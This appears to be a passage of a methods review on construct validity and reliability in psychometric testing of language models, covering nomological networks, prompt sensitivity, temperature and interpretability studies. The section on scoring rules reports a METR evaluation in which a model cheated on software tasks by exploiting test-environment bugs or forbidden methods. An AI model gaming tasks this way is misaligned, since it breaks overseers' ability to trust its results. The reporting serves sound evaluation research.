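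### Freiesleben's proposal for language models

Freiesleben argues that the nomological account is the best one available for language models, partly because it lets researchers study reasoning in a model without first showing that reasoning exists inside it, which is the feature that troubles Borsboom. The inferential account, which Samuel Messick and Michael Kane developed, doesn't require researchers to show this either. They judge whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. But Freiesleben thinks this account gives researchers too little help in working out what "reasoning" means.

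Freiesleben also responds to the sketchwork objection. Psychologists' networks are thin partly because it is hard to get the same people to take tests of many constructs. A language model can take far more tests, so researchers could fill in more of the network. The fuller network should rule out many rival constructs, though more than one might still fit.

For reasoning, Freiesleben would start with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory of human cognitive abilities, which has three levels. The lowest level covers narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, judging a syllogism or planning several steps ahead. The middle level covers broad abilities, including reasoning, processing speed and working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it). The top level is a general factor, *g*, which explains why people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others.

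Researchers would then take four steps:

1. **Define the network.** They specify which tasks make up reasoning, how much weight each has, and how reasoning relates to other abilities. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning should correlate positively with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence.
2. **Build a benchmark for each task.** The items should represent the task, and the models shouldn't have seen them in training. Two independent benchmarks for the same task should give similar results. If a company wants to use the score to choose a model for filling in tax forms, the score should also predict how well models do that.
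3. **Check the correlations.** Researchers calculate each model's reasoning score as a weighted average of its task scores. They do the same for the other abilities and see whether the correlations across many models match the network.
4. **Resolve conflicts.** If the correlations don't match, they revise the benchmarks or the network and repeat the process.

Existing benchmarks allow a rough version of the correlation check. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, who looked for several CHC abilities in models and found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

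These results fit CHC theory's claim that abilities are positively correlated, but they provide little discriminant evidence. If scores on nearly all benchmarks rise together, a "reasoning" score may mostly reflect whatever makes a model good in general, such as its size or amount of training. There may be exceptions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only .04 between a test of writing code and a test of hard general knowledge, although the analysis required only five models per correlation.

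### Blaming the test or the theory

Freiesleben mentions research suggesting that models can be very good at reasoning and very poor at working memory. According to CHC theory, the two should go together. Cronbach and Meehl list three ways to interpret a failed prediction: the test doesn't measure the construct, the network is wrong, or the study was badly designed. We can't determine from the result alone which is right. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. A hypothesis yields predictions only in combination with other assumptions, so when a prediction fails, any of them could be wrong.

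Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because machine-learning researchers are only beginning to validate them properly. For instance, a model may have memorised the answers to reasoning problems in its training data, and researchers can check this by testing it on newly written problems. It is sensible to start by suspecting the benchmarks, but if researchers kept replacing them until the scores matched the human network, the match would no longer be evidence that the network applies to models.

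Cronbach and Meehl argue that whether to doubt the test or the theory depends on how much independent support each has. If three teachers complain that a child with an IQ of 135 is stupid, psychologists look for something that affected the child's schoolwork or misled the teachers, rather than blaming the test, because the test has a good record. Neither the benchmarks nor CHC theory has a comparable record for language models, so it's hard to know which to trust.

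### Does the word name a different construct?

Suppose the benchmarks turn out to be sound and the relations in models still differ from those in people. The nomological account then seems to imply that models have a different construct:

1. A construct is defined by its relations to other constructs and to observations.
2. These relations are different in language models.
3. Therefore a word such as "reasoning" names a different construct when we apply it to models.

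Cronbach and Meehl say that altering a network in effect redefines the construct, and Freiesleben agrees that researchers with different networks have different conceptions of reasoning. But taken strictly, the first claim has implausible consequences. Whenever psychologists discovered a new law about anxiety, they would be studying a different construct from before. And if anxiety were related to income in one country but not in another, it would be a different construct in each country.

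The second premise also needs care. Lin describes simulations of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter orders the participant to give electric shocks to a "learner". Zakazov and colleagues found that models prompted to be highly agreeable disobeyed much earlier than models without a personality prompt. Many of the agreeable models stopped before the learner showed any distress, when the least agreeable models were still obeying. Lin presents this as a case where the network of relations between constructs is inverted.

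But it may not mean that "agreeableness" is a different construct in models. The prompt may have made the models kind without making them agreeable in other ways, or they may have recognised a famous experiment. Agreeableness also includes concern for others and willingness to go along with them, which conflict when someone orders you to hurt a stranger. People and models could have the same trait but resolve this conflict differently.

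A missing relation is weaker evidence than an inverted one that a construct is different in language models. Language models don't have palms, so they are not counterexamples to the law that anxious people's palms sweat. Similarly, we can't take the sun's temperature with a mercury thermometer, but this doesn't show that the sun has a different kind of temperature.

One reply to the identity argument is that only a core of laws has to be the same. Schimmack similarly expects that, as networks develop, core measures will fix a construct's meaning while researchers keep revising peripheral relations. For reasoning, the core might be that success on one kind of inference problem carries over to others, including unfamiliar ones, and that problems get harder as they require more steps. The relation to processing speed could be peripheral.

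This reply is plausible, but it makes Borsboom's objection harder to answer, since more constructs will fit a smaller set of laws. If the only core law were that success carries over between familiar kinds of problem, a model that had memorized a huge number of similar problems might satisfy it without reasoning much. Researchers would also have to choose the core laws before seeing how models perform. Otherwise they could pick the ones that models happen to satisfy.

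Freiesleben would start with the human network because readers will draw human inferences from the word "reasoning" anyway. This is a good reason to test models against that network, but it isn't evidence that models fit it. If they don't, researchers should qualify or replace the word, and that is much the same practical conclusion as the identity argument's.

Researchers can also revise the network to cover both people and models. Cronbach and Meehl allow them to split a construct into types or add conditions to a law. For example, researchers might propose that working memory limits reasoning only when the reasoner can't write anything down. This might explain why a model that writes out its steps reasons well despite a poor working memory. If the revised law is right, working memory should also matter less for people with pencil and paper, so researchers could test it on people as well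 as models.

But Cronbach and Meehl require fresh data for any such revision. *Why Conventional Practices in Construct Validation Provide Limited Evidence of Construct Validity* identifies after-the-fact changes to the network as one of three common practices that weaken validation. If researchers can always explain away a failed prediction, successful predictions provide little evidence either. And if they change a law for models alone, they end up with two networks, which is the claim made in the identity argument.

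Some critics argue that the constructs in people and models are different because their causes are different. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) attributes *g* in people to shared neural resources, genes and processing efficiency. It attributes the general factor in models to correlations in training data, architecture, sensitivity to prompts and how models divide text into tokens. It presents the conclusion that the two have nothing in common as a theorem, but supports it with a list of causes rather than a proof. On the nomological account, a difference in causes would matter only if laws about those causes were part of the construct's core.

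### Describing the network and fitting it

A language model can describe in detail how human constructs are related even if its own test scores don't show the same relations. *ALIGNS* (Larsen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used a system based on a language model to map relations among more than 550,000 indicators from psychology, medicine and other fields. The map describes human constructs and their measures, so even if it is accurate, we can't infer from it that the system has any of those constructs.

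*Measuring the menu, not the food* distinguishes semantic relations, which hold because of what words mean, from empirical ones. Anyone who agrees with "I worry a lot" should also agree with "I am often worried", because the statements mean nearly the same thing. But we can't work out from the meaning of "anxious" that anxious students think less well under electric shock. A model that understands the words can get the semantic relations right on a questionnaire without being anxious. It may also have read about the shock experiments, so its answers could match some empirical relations too, especially if it is playing an anxious persona.

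Researchers have to measure what the model does to find out whether the model itself fits the network. For example, a model may have learned from textbooks that people reason less well while remembering a list of numbers. To test whether this law holds for the model, researchers would have to give it reasoning problems with and without a list to remember and compare its accuracy.

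## Turning a construct into questions, tasks and scores

To test whether remembering a list makes a model reason less well, an experimenter has to choose the list, the problems, the prompt and a way of marking the answers. These choices make up the operational definition. Operationalism, which the physicist Percy Bridgman set out in 1927, is the stronger view that a concept is nothing more than the operations for measuring it. On a strict reading, length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing a light signal are different concepts, even if the results are the same.

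### Why one operation is not enough

Operationalism would define hunger as the number of hours since an animal last ate. This would spare psychologists a lot of argument, because anyone with a clock can measure it. Cronbach and Meehl rejected operationalism because theorists nearly always mean more than that by "hunger", such as a tissue need.

Thurstone and Chave validated a questionnaire on attitudes to the church by comparing churchgoers with people who didn't go. If the two groups had scored the same, this would have counted heavily against the questionnaire. A perfect match between scores and attendance would also have been suspicious, because some people go to church only to please their families, and some who think well of it stay at home. Attendance and questionnaire answers both reflect other things besides attitude, so a researcher with only one of these measures can't tell which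 part of the result comes from the attitude.

Two psychologists, Spiker and McCandless, wanted to replace validation with a record of how well each test predicts other observed variables. A new test could take over an old test's record if it predicted scores on the old one. Cronbach and Meehl replied that this works only if the two tests correlate so highly that neither reliably measures anything the other doesn't. They added that counsellors need general constructs such as anxiety because they often have to forecast what someone will do in a situation for which nobody has recorded a correlation.

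Suppose a language model scores 4.6 for extraversion with one prompt and 3.2 with another. A strict operationalist would say that the prompts measure two different concepts, so the scores don't conflict. But a researcher who reports "the model's extraversion" is claiming something that should hold for both prompts.

### Decisions that a printed form makes for people

A researcher who gives a questionnaire to a language model has to make several decisions about the procedure, including whether to keep earlier questions in the model's context when asking the next one. When a person fills in a printed questionnaire, the form settles most of the procedure, and the researcher doesn't have to decide whether the person will remember earlier questions.

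| Decision | Some possible settings |
|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Ask how accurately a statement describes "you", or how much "you" are like the person described |
| Option labels | A to E, 1 to 5, or i to v |
| Option order | "Very accurate" first or last |
| Context | A fresh conversation for each item, one running conversation, or batches of items |
| Temperature | 0 or something higher |
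| Form of the answer | Written text, with or without reasoning first, or the probabilities of the options |
| Model version | A dated release, or whatever the company currently offers under that name |
| Scoring rule | Treat a refusal as missing, or discard the whole run |

The scoring rule alone can greatly change a result. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time people would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

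In some runs the model cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and the estimate depended on how METR counted the runs with cheating.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
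| Count them as failures (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

The rules at the top and bottom of the table fit different constructs. A run with cheating is a failure if "capability" means doing the work as instructed, but a success if it means getting a passing result by any route. Even under the stricter meaning, counting cheating as failure may underestimate capability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly.

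Excluding the runs in which the model cheated left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. It would also bias the results in the model's favor if the model cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't otherwise do.

METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model's software skills were not far ahead of those of other leading models. METR also believes the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the effect of the scoring rule may depend on the prompt.

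### Three kinds of reliability

Researchers can check the consistency of a score in several ways. For retest reliability, they give the same test to the same subjects twice and correlate the scores. For parallel-forms reliability, they correlate scores on two versions of the test that should be equivalent, such as two wordings. For internal consistency, they measure how strongly the items in one test correlate with each other.

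The usual measure of internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. If a test has *k* items with equal variances and an average correlation of r̄ between them, then

α = k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄).

Ten items with an average correlation of .30 give an alpha of 3 / 3.7, or about .81. Alpha can therefore be high even if the items are only loosely related, as long as there are enough of them.

According to Lin, established tests for people usually have reliabilities between .70 and .90. The Big Five Inventory-2, for example, has retest reliabilities of .76 to .84 over eight weeks. (The "Big Five" are the personality traits openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.)

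A reliability coefficient is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between subjects:

r(xx) = real variance / (real variance + error variance).

Low reliability limits how strongly a test can correlate with anything else. If the errors in two measures are independent, the correlation we observe between them equals the correlation between the underlying quantities multiplied by √(r(xx)·r(yy)). The underlying correlation can't be more than 1, so

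r(xy) ≤ √(r(xx)·r(yy)).

If a personality test has a reliability of .40, the highest correlation we could expect with a perfectly reliable criterion is √.40, or about .63. If the criterion's reliability is .80, the ceiling drops to √(.40 × .80), or about .57. In Cronbach and Meehl's invented example, test X correlated .68 with the Taylor Anxiety scale. With a reliability of .40, X could not have reached that figure even if the Taylor scale were perfectly reliable.

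The assumption of independent errors can fail for language models. If researchers give a model two questionnaires with the same option labels, a habit of choosing one label could affect both scores and might push their correlation above the ceiling. A surprisingly high correlation between two unreliable tests is therefore a reason to look for a shared source of error.

### Moral dilemmas with new labels

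Changes in wording that would hardly affect a person can change a model's answers, which is a failure of parallel-forms reliability. Experiments on moral dilemmas show how this can make a model appear to have a preference it doesn't have.

In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. Each scenario offered two outcomes, "Case 1" and "Case 2", with different victims. Takemoto concluded that the models broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, although PaLM 2 and Llama 2 deviated in other ways.

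In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) first repeated the experiment on the smallest Llama 2 model with 50,000 scenarios and got almost the same results. When they switched to the labels "(A)" and "(B)", the model's apparent preferences reversed because it nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer.

The original scenarios were unbalanced, so a model that always picked the same label appeared to have preferences about victims. The option that saved more people was Case 1 in about three-quarters of the scenarios that compared numbers of victims. The option that saved pets rather than humans was also Case 1 about three-quarters of the time. A model that chose Case 1 without reading further would therefore seem to favor saving more people and to favor pets over humans.

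Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios and gave them to several models in 16 formulations, which differed in the labels, the order of the outcomes, the punctuation and small details of the instructions. As a control, they also used scenarios with an obvious answer, where the car could either kill pedestrians or spare them. The table shows their results for four models (7B means seven billion parameters).

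| Model | Dilemmas with the same answer in all 16 formulations | Obvious cases correct, "Case" labels | Obvious cases correct, letter labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 89.5% | 51.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.01% | 88.4% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.28% | 94.3% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.61% | 99.4% | 94.1% |

With letter labels, Llama 2 did no better than chance even on the obvious cases, so we can learn very little from its answers to the dilemmas. Llama 3.1 70B clearly understood the task, yet it gave a consistent answer to only about one dilemma in eight.

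Agreement across all 16 formulations is a demanding standard, so that figure sounds worse than it is. A model that gave its usual answer 90% of the time under each formulation, independently of the others, would be fully consistent on only about 19% of dilemmas (0.9¹⁶).

The inconsistency also depended on the type of dilemma. Changing the prompt altered Llama 3.1 70B's answer 16% of the time on average when the outcomes differed only in whether humans or pets survived, and 70% of the time when they differed only in the victims' gender. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models can't reason morally about dilemmas. But someone who values men's and women's lives equally and has to choose might also be swayed by the order of the options. Unstable answers about gender may just mean that the model has no preference, which a forced-choice test counts as inconsistency.

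### Personality items in different prompts

Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, took three prompts from earlier studies by different research groups. One labelled the options with letters, another with numbers, and the third just asked for a score from 1 to 5. They used each prompt to give 300 personality items to ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models, with the temperature close to 0. They then repeated this with the options or the scale reversed.

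ChatGPT's average extraversion score was 4.57 with letters, 3.22 with numbered options and 2.47 with the bare scale. The highest and lowest scores differ by about half the length of the scale. For each model, Gupta and colleagues ran 30 statistical comparisons between prompts and found significant differences in 29 for ChatGPT and in 19 to 26 for the Llama models. A self-assessment has no correct answer, so they saw no way to decide which prompt gave the right score.

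Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-3.5 the 44-item Big Five Inventory in 2,500 settings, combining five instructions (including versions of the three that Gupta and colleagues used), five wordings of the items, ten languages, five kinds of label and two option orders. They then compared the model's average score under each instruction, wording, language, kind of label and option order with its average under the alternatives. Only 7 of the 135 comparisons differed by more than 0.15 points.

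Huang and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5's scores varied less across the settings than scores vary between people. For openness, the standard deviation was 0.3 for GPT-3.5 and 0.7 for people. They took this as evidence of reliability, but the 0.3 is error within one subject, while the 0.7 mostly reflects differences between subjects.

To get a reliability coefficient, we would also need to know how much models differ from one another. If their real scores had a standard deviation of 0.7, an error of 0.3 would give a reliability of 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about .84. If the standard deviation were only 0.3, the reliability would be .50. A questionnaire that reliably distinguishes between people could therefore be poor at distinguishing between models.

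Huang and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Gupta and colleagues because they averaged the answers, while Gupta and colleagues chose the most likely answer from a sample of 5 or 10. This explanation doesn't fit well with Gupta and colleagues' report that they ran the models at a temperature of 0.01 to get the most probable answer directly. Huang and colleagues used almost the same temperature, 0.

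Two other differences seem more important. Huang and colleagues put 17 to 27 items into each prompt, so the model's earlier ratings were in its context when it answered later items. Averaging over hundreds of settings can also hide effects that cancel out. If letters raise a score when "agree" comes first and lower it when "agree" comes last, the average for letters may look normal. Both groups could then be right, because the average over many prompts may be stable even if the score from any one prompt is not.

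Huang and colleagues also tested stability over time by giving GPT-3.5 the inventory every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024. OpenAI changed the model's version during this period. The researchers compared each trait's highest and lowest scores with its average and found a significant difference in only one of ten comparisons (the highest agreeableness score was 4.37, against an average of 4.20). This is good evidence about two versions of one model, but Lin warns that other updates have changed models' responses to identical prompts, so researchers need to check reliability again for each version.

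### What newer models show

All of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, a 2026 conference paper, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues tested a much wider range of model sizes, from one billion to more than 600 billion parameters. They gave the models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. Each model answered the items in 250 random orders, and they also tried 100 paraphrases of each item.

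Larger models were steadier, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 for single items on a five-point scale, at temperature 0. A trait score averages about nine items, so its standard deviation would be only about 0.1 if the errors were independent. They may not be, because a different order can shift many answers in the same direction. Tosato and colleagues also caution that larger models gave more extreme answers, so some of their steadiness may come from having less room to vary near the end of the scale.

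Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation made models above 50 billion parameters more consistent and smaller ones much less consistent. Letting models reason before answering usually made their answers more variable. This was also true of the newest models in that comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025. Tosato and colleagues think this happens because a model produces different justifications in different runs, which lead it to different answers.

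The researchers also rewrote items that assume a human life, changing "Is depressed, blue", for example, to "Focuses on negative aspects". The new items were about as unstable as the originals. Items that assume less about the subject may fit a model's conceptual definition better, but this result gives no reason to expect them to produce more reliable scores.

Other studies from 2026 find that retest reliability is often good if the context stays the same. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found that models' default personality scores barely changed over five neutral trials but shifted when the prompt described a location or an event. The shifts were largest in systems that use language models as agents, such as AutoGen, which showed large drops in conscientiousness scores.

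A persona that gives repeatable scores in fresh conversations can still change during a longer one. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models answered a clinical questionnaire in the role of a patient. Over 50 separate runs, five of the six models varied by only 2–4% on average. But when the researchers added nine neutral exchanges to the conversation, scores drifted upwards in four of the five models tested. In *Stable Personas* (2026), personas' self-ratings hardly changed during long conversations, while observers' ratings of the stronger personas fell, a change that repeating the self-ratings alone would have missed.

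*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two other models on 2,939 everyday moral dilemmas from Reddit. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the judgement stayed the same after small changes to the text but changed when the researchers altered the story's point of view. Judgements were least stable in ambiguous cases, and models that gave different answers when asked the same question again were also more likely to change their answer when the wording changed. This fits the idea that some of the instability comes from forcing a verdict where the model has no firm one.

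### Test items in the training data

If a model saw the test items in training, which Ye and colleagues call data contamination, it may have memorised the answers. A personality test has no correct answers to memorise, but the items of the Big Five Inventory are all over the internet, often next to explanations of which trait each one measures. A model could learn from these pages that someone who agrees with one extraversion item should agree with the others.

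Contamination is hard to detect with reliability statistics because it can improve them. A memorised answer is the same every time, and a model that has learned which items belong together will give answers with a high alpha. Lin suggests that GPT-3.5's personality scores may be stable because familiar items activate familiar associations, citing research in which models' answers lost coherence when the prompts used less familiar phrasing.

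Huang and colleagues tried to prevent this by having GPT-4 paraphrase the items. This rules out word-for-word recall, but a paraphrase of "I am the life of the party" is still recognisable. Tosato and colleagues used items that were further from the originals. The models were less certain of their individual answers to these items, as we would expect with unfamiliar text, but the answers varied no more than those to the original items. This is some evidence that familiarity doesn't explain most of the stability, though it doesn't show where the answers come from. For ability tests, researchers can also alter old problems, as they have done with stories that test whether a model can track what a character believes.

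### The cost of temperature 0

Many of these researchers set the temperature to 0 or close to it. This makes retest reliability almost perfect, but chatbots usually run at higher temperatures, where their answers vary. Lin points out that the most reliable setting may therefore be the least representative of ordinary use.

Temperature 0 can also exaggerate the effect of a prompt. Suppose that two wordings of an item give these probabilities, with no chance of a 1 or a 2:

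| | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Result at temperature 0 | Average answer when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 35% | 40% | 25% | 4 | 3.90 |
| Wording B | 40% | 35% | 25% | 3 | 3.85 |

At temperature 0, the model answers 4 every time with wording A and 3 every time with wording B, so it looks perfectly consistent within each wording, and the two scores differ by a whole point. If the researcher samples answers in proportion to these probabilities, the model looks inconsistent within each wording, but the averages differ by only 0.05. Some of the large effects of wording and order in the experiments above may have arisen from using temperature 0.

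Reading the probabilities directly would give these averages without any sampling. But some companies don't release the probabilities, and Tosato and colleagues couldn't get them for the Claude models. If a model reasons before it answers, the probabilities depend on the reasoning it has just written, so one reading isn't enough. Tosato and colleagues also note that reasoning models perform poorly at temperature 0, and they ran those models at 0.6.

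For a claim about how a model behaves in ordinary use, it makes more sense to sample many answers at an ordinary temperature and report how much they vary. The researcher has to vary the prompts too, because even a thousand answers to one prompt don't show how the model would answer the same question worded differently.

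## Whether the attribute must exist in the model and cause the score

Suppose a researcher varies the prompts and samples many answers, and a language model's average anxiety score stays close to 3.4 out of 5. The score might be stable because the model is anxious, or because it has learned how people tend to fill in anxiety questionnaires. Psychometricians disagree about what it would take for the score to measure anxiety. Some require that anxiety exist in the model and affect its answers, while others require a sound argument for whatever someone wants to conclude from the score.

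### The causal account

In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define a test as valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. A bathroom scale is valid for weight in this sense because heavier people compress its spring further.

This definition separates validity from validation. Borsboom compares validity to truth, in that a test is either valid or not, even if nobody knows which. Validation is the work of finding out whether a test is valid, and researchers can do it carefully and still reach the wrong answer.

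In an earlier paper, *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh called a test valid if the sentence "Scores on test X measure attribute Y" is true, but found that whether it is true depends on what "measure" means. On one strict theory, numbers must match observed relations between people. IQ scores fail this requirement, since people with different patterns of answers can get the same score. In classical test theory, a person's "true score" is the average they would get over endless repetitions, so every test perfectly measures its own true score. They concluded, to their surprise, that choosing between such theories involves norms and values. Borsboom later gave up this conclusion and argued that all measurement assumes an attribute that affects the result.

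Borsboom thinks researchers already assume that a real attribute produces the differences in test scores when they try to rule out rival explanations, as Cronbach and Meehl did with academic aspiration for test X. A rival explanation has to compete with another claim, and that claim can't just be that the test is useful. The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale comes in a heavy box that would be useful for hitting people, but this has no bearing on whether the test measures intelligence.

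Borsboom also objects to defining validity by correlation. The loudness of thunder and the intensity of lightning both depend on the strength and distance of the discharge, so measurements of the two may correlate perfectly. But a device that measures loudness doesn't measure the intensity of the lightning, because that intensity doesn't cause the loudness.

A correlation also depends on which subjects take the test. If a set of rods all have the same length, their measurements can't correlate with length, even if the metre stick is perfect. The causal claim is that the measurements would differ if the lengths did. Similarly, if all the leading chatbots were equally agreeable, an agreeableness questionnaire might show no useful correlations across them and still be valid.

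Another of Borsboom's examples is a problem for the definition. Height and weight correlate about .80 in the general population, and Borsboom says it would be absurd to conclude that a bathroom scale measures height. But taller people weigh more partly because they are taller, so differences in height cause differences in the scale's reading. The definition seems to need a restriction on which causal routes count. Without one, a questionnaire given to language models might count as a valid measure of the number of polite conversations in their post-training data.

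Borsboom accepts that a test can be valid for several attributes. The height of grass can measure the genetic quality of the seeds, but if a gardener has mown half the lawn, it also measures which half was mown. IQ scores depend on dyslexia and motivation as well as intelligence. To measure one attribute, researchers have to keep the others from varying or block their effects. For example, if a language model tends to choose "(B)", they can block the effect of that tendency on the score by balancing the option labels.

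Borsboom doesn't recognise degrees of validity, because an attribute either causes the score or doesn't. How precisely a test measures the attribute is a separate question, and a valid test can be very unreliable. The unstable questionnaire scores of language models therefore don't prove that the questionnaires are invalid, but they do make validity harder to assess.

Borsboom claims only that differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their IQ scores, not that John's intelligence causes John's score. This avoids treating intelligence as a process inside each person.

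Some scores don't measure anything in this sense. Researchers often calculate socioeconomic status from salary, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise increases someone's status, but status isn't a hidden quantity that caused the pay rise. Borsboom calls such a score an index. If a model's "reasoning" is defined as the weighted average of its scores on several tasks, as in one step of Freiesleben's proposal, it looks like an index too. It could still be useful for comparing models, but it couldn't explain why a model does well on the tasks.

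### Validity as an argument

Samuel Messick, whose 1989 chapter shaped the modern consensus, defined validity as "an integrated evaluative judgment" of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions and actions that people base on test scores. Michael Kane developed this into an approach in which testers argue for a proposed interpretation of the scores and check the argument's assumptions. On this interpretive account, the same anxiety score may be a good reason to offer a patient an interview with a clinician but a bad reason to reject a job applicant.

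The *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014), which the American Educational Research Association publishes with two other professional bodies, follows this approach. Sireci and Padilla describe how testers can build a validity argument from the five sources of evidence in the *Standards*. The examples of failure in the table come from Lin.

| Source of evidence | What researchers ask | How it might fail for a language model |
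|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover the construct? | A moral reasoning test contains only trolley problems and leaves out care and virtue |
| Response processes | Do test-takers reach their answers in the way that the interpretation assumes? | A model agrees that it feels anxious in social situations because such words often occur together |
| Internal structure | Do answers to different items go together as the theory predicts? | A model endorses everything that sounds desirable, so separate traits merge into one |
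| Relations to other variables | Do scores correlate with other measures as the theory predicts? | A model with a high conscientiousness score is no better at completing tasks |
| Consequences | What follows from interpreting the scores in this way? | Researchers mistake a stereotype from the training text for a stable attitude of the model |

Testers don't need equally strong evidence from each source. If a school uses a spelling test only to find children who need more practice, evidence about the test's content matters most.

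Evidence about response processes matters more for a claim that a language model is anxious than it usually does for the same claim about a person. A model that only imitates anxious writing could still give answers that correlate in the expected way, so researchers need to know how it produces them. The accounts are largely compatible here, since Borsboom and colleagues want validation research to study the processes by which an attribute affects the score.

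### Is the interpretive account too broad?

Borsboom objects that the interpretive account combines goals that can conflict. Suppose a medical school uses IQ scores to select trainees from two ethnic groups. If the test measures intelligence the same way in both groups, but intelligence varies more in one of them, the same score will generally predict different job performance in each. To get the best doctors, the school might need a cut-off of 115 for one group and 120 for the other, which many people would consider unfair. A single cut-off would select worse doctors. A different test could allow accurate predictions with a single cut-off, but it would be a biased measure of intelligence.

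Measurement and prediction can conflict even when fairness is not at issue. A good test of extraversion has items that correlate with one another, because they all reflect the same trait. A tester who wants to predict how often people join group discussions would prefer items that correlate as little as possible, so that each adds new information. Borsboom doubts that one "degree of validity" could cover both kinds of test.

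These examples count against adding everything up into a total, but they are less of a problem for someone who evaluates each claim separately. That person can conclude that a test measures intelligence well, predicts performance moderately well and would have unfair consequences if a school used it in a certain way.

Borsboom's other example is a "number test" whose only instruction is to write down a number between 70 and 130. The interpretation "these scores measure no psychological attribute" has excellent support, yet nobody would call the test valid. The example shows that a valid interpretation is different from a valid test, but not which of them testers should care about. A company deciding whether to rely on a model's benchmark score needs support for the specific inference it would draw from that score.

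A more serious objection, from Freiesleben, is that the interpretive account does little to help researchers work out what the construct is. Kane accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network. Some writers therefore combine the accounts. They use a network to give the construct its meaning, an argument to justify each use of the score, and a causal explanation where one is available.

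*A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology* (2022) distinguishes construct validity, which a measure has relative to a construct, from "construct legitimacy", which belongs to the construct itself. A questionnaire might accurately measure a language model's tendency to describe itself as worried. But a better questionnaire can't settle whether that tendency should count as a form of anxiety, because that is a question about the construct.

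### What the attribute could be in a model

On the causal account, a researcher has to say what exists in the model and how it varies. Proneness to anxiety would have to lie in the model's parameters, and it could differ between models. A passing state of anxiety would have to lie in the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes text, which change with every token.

Freiesleben doubts that researchers can show that such attributes exist in a model. It isn't clear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning or morality as an internal attribute, rather than merely behave like someone who has it. A defender of the causal account can point to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its outputs. If a component demonstrably causes a pattern of behaviour, that component might be the attribute. Freiesleben answers that most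 existing results concern narrow things, such as Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition, and that nobody has found a robust mapping between components and reasoning.

Several studies have looked inside models for representations of personality traits. Their results support different claims, only some of which are about the model's own traits.

### Representing other people's traits

Hsu, Chou and Chen (*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) gave each model a real person's answers on one psychological scale and asked it to predict that person's answers on six others. They used answers from 272 people. The 14 models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and had from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Some were base models, which have only been pre-trained, and others were instruct models, which developers have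 also trained to follow instructions.

The models reproduced the pattern of correlations between the scales but exaggerated it. Their correlations were higher than the human ones even after Hsu and colleagues corrected the human figures for unreliability, so noise in the human answers, which weakens correlations, does not fully explain the difference.

They then compared the models' activations for different constructs. In large instruct models, but not in base models, the relations between the directions of these activations matched the relations between the scales. Across the 14 models, those with a stronger internal match tended to make more exaggerated predictions (r = .68), and controlling for model size made almost no difference. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about .23 to .89 even if the models were independent, and models from the same family aren't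 fully independent.

Hsu and colleagues also found that the exaggeration varied less inside the models (1.38 to 1.77) than in their answers (0.53 to 1.53). They infer that the models differ mainly in how they turn their representations into answers. The method for reading the activations had a baseline of about 1.3 in a test on artificial data, so much of the apparent exaggeration inside the models may come from the method. However, differences between the models remained after the researchers subtracted the baseline.

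This is evidence that models represent how human traits correlate. But the traits belong to the 272 people, and a model can represent traits it does not have.

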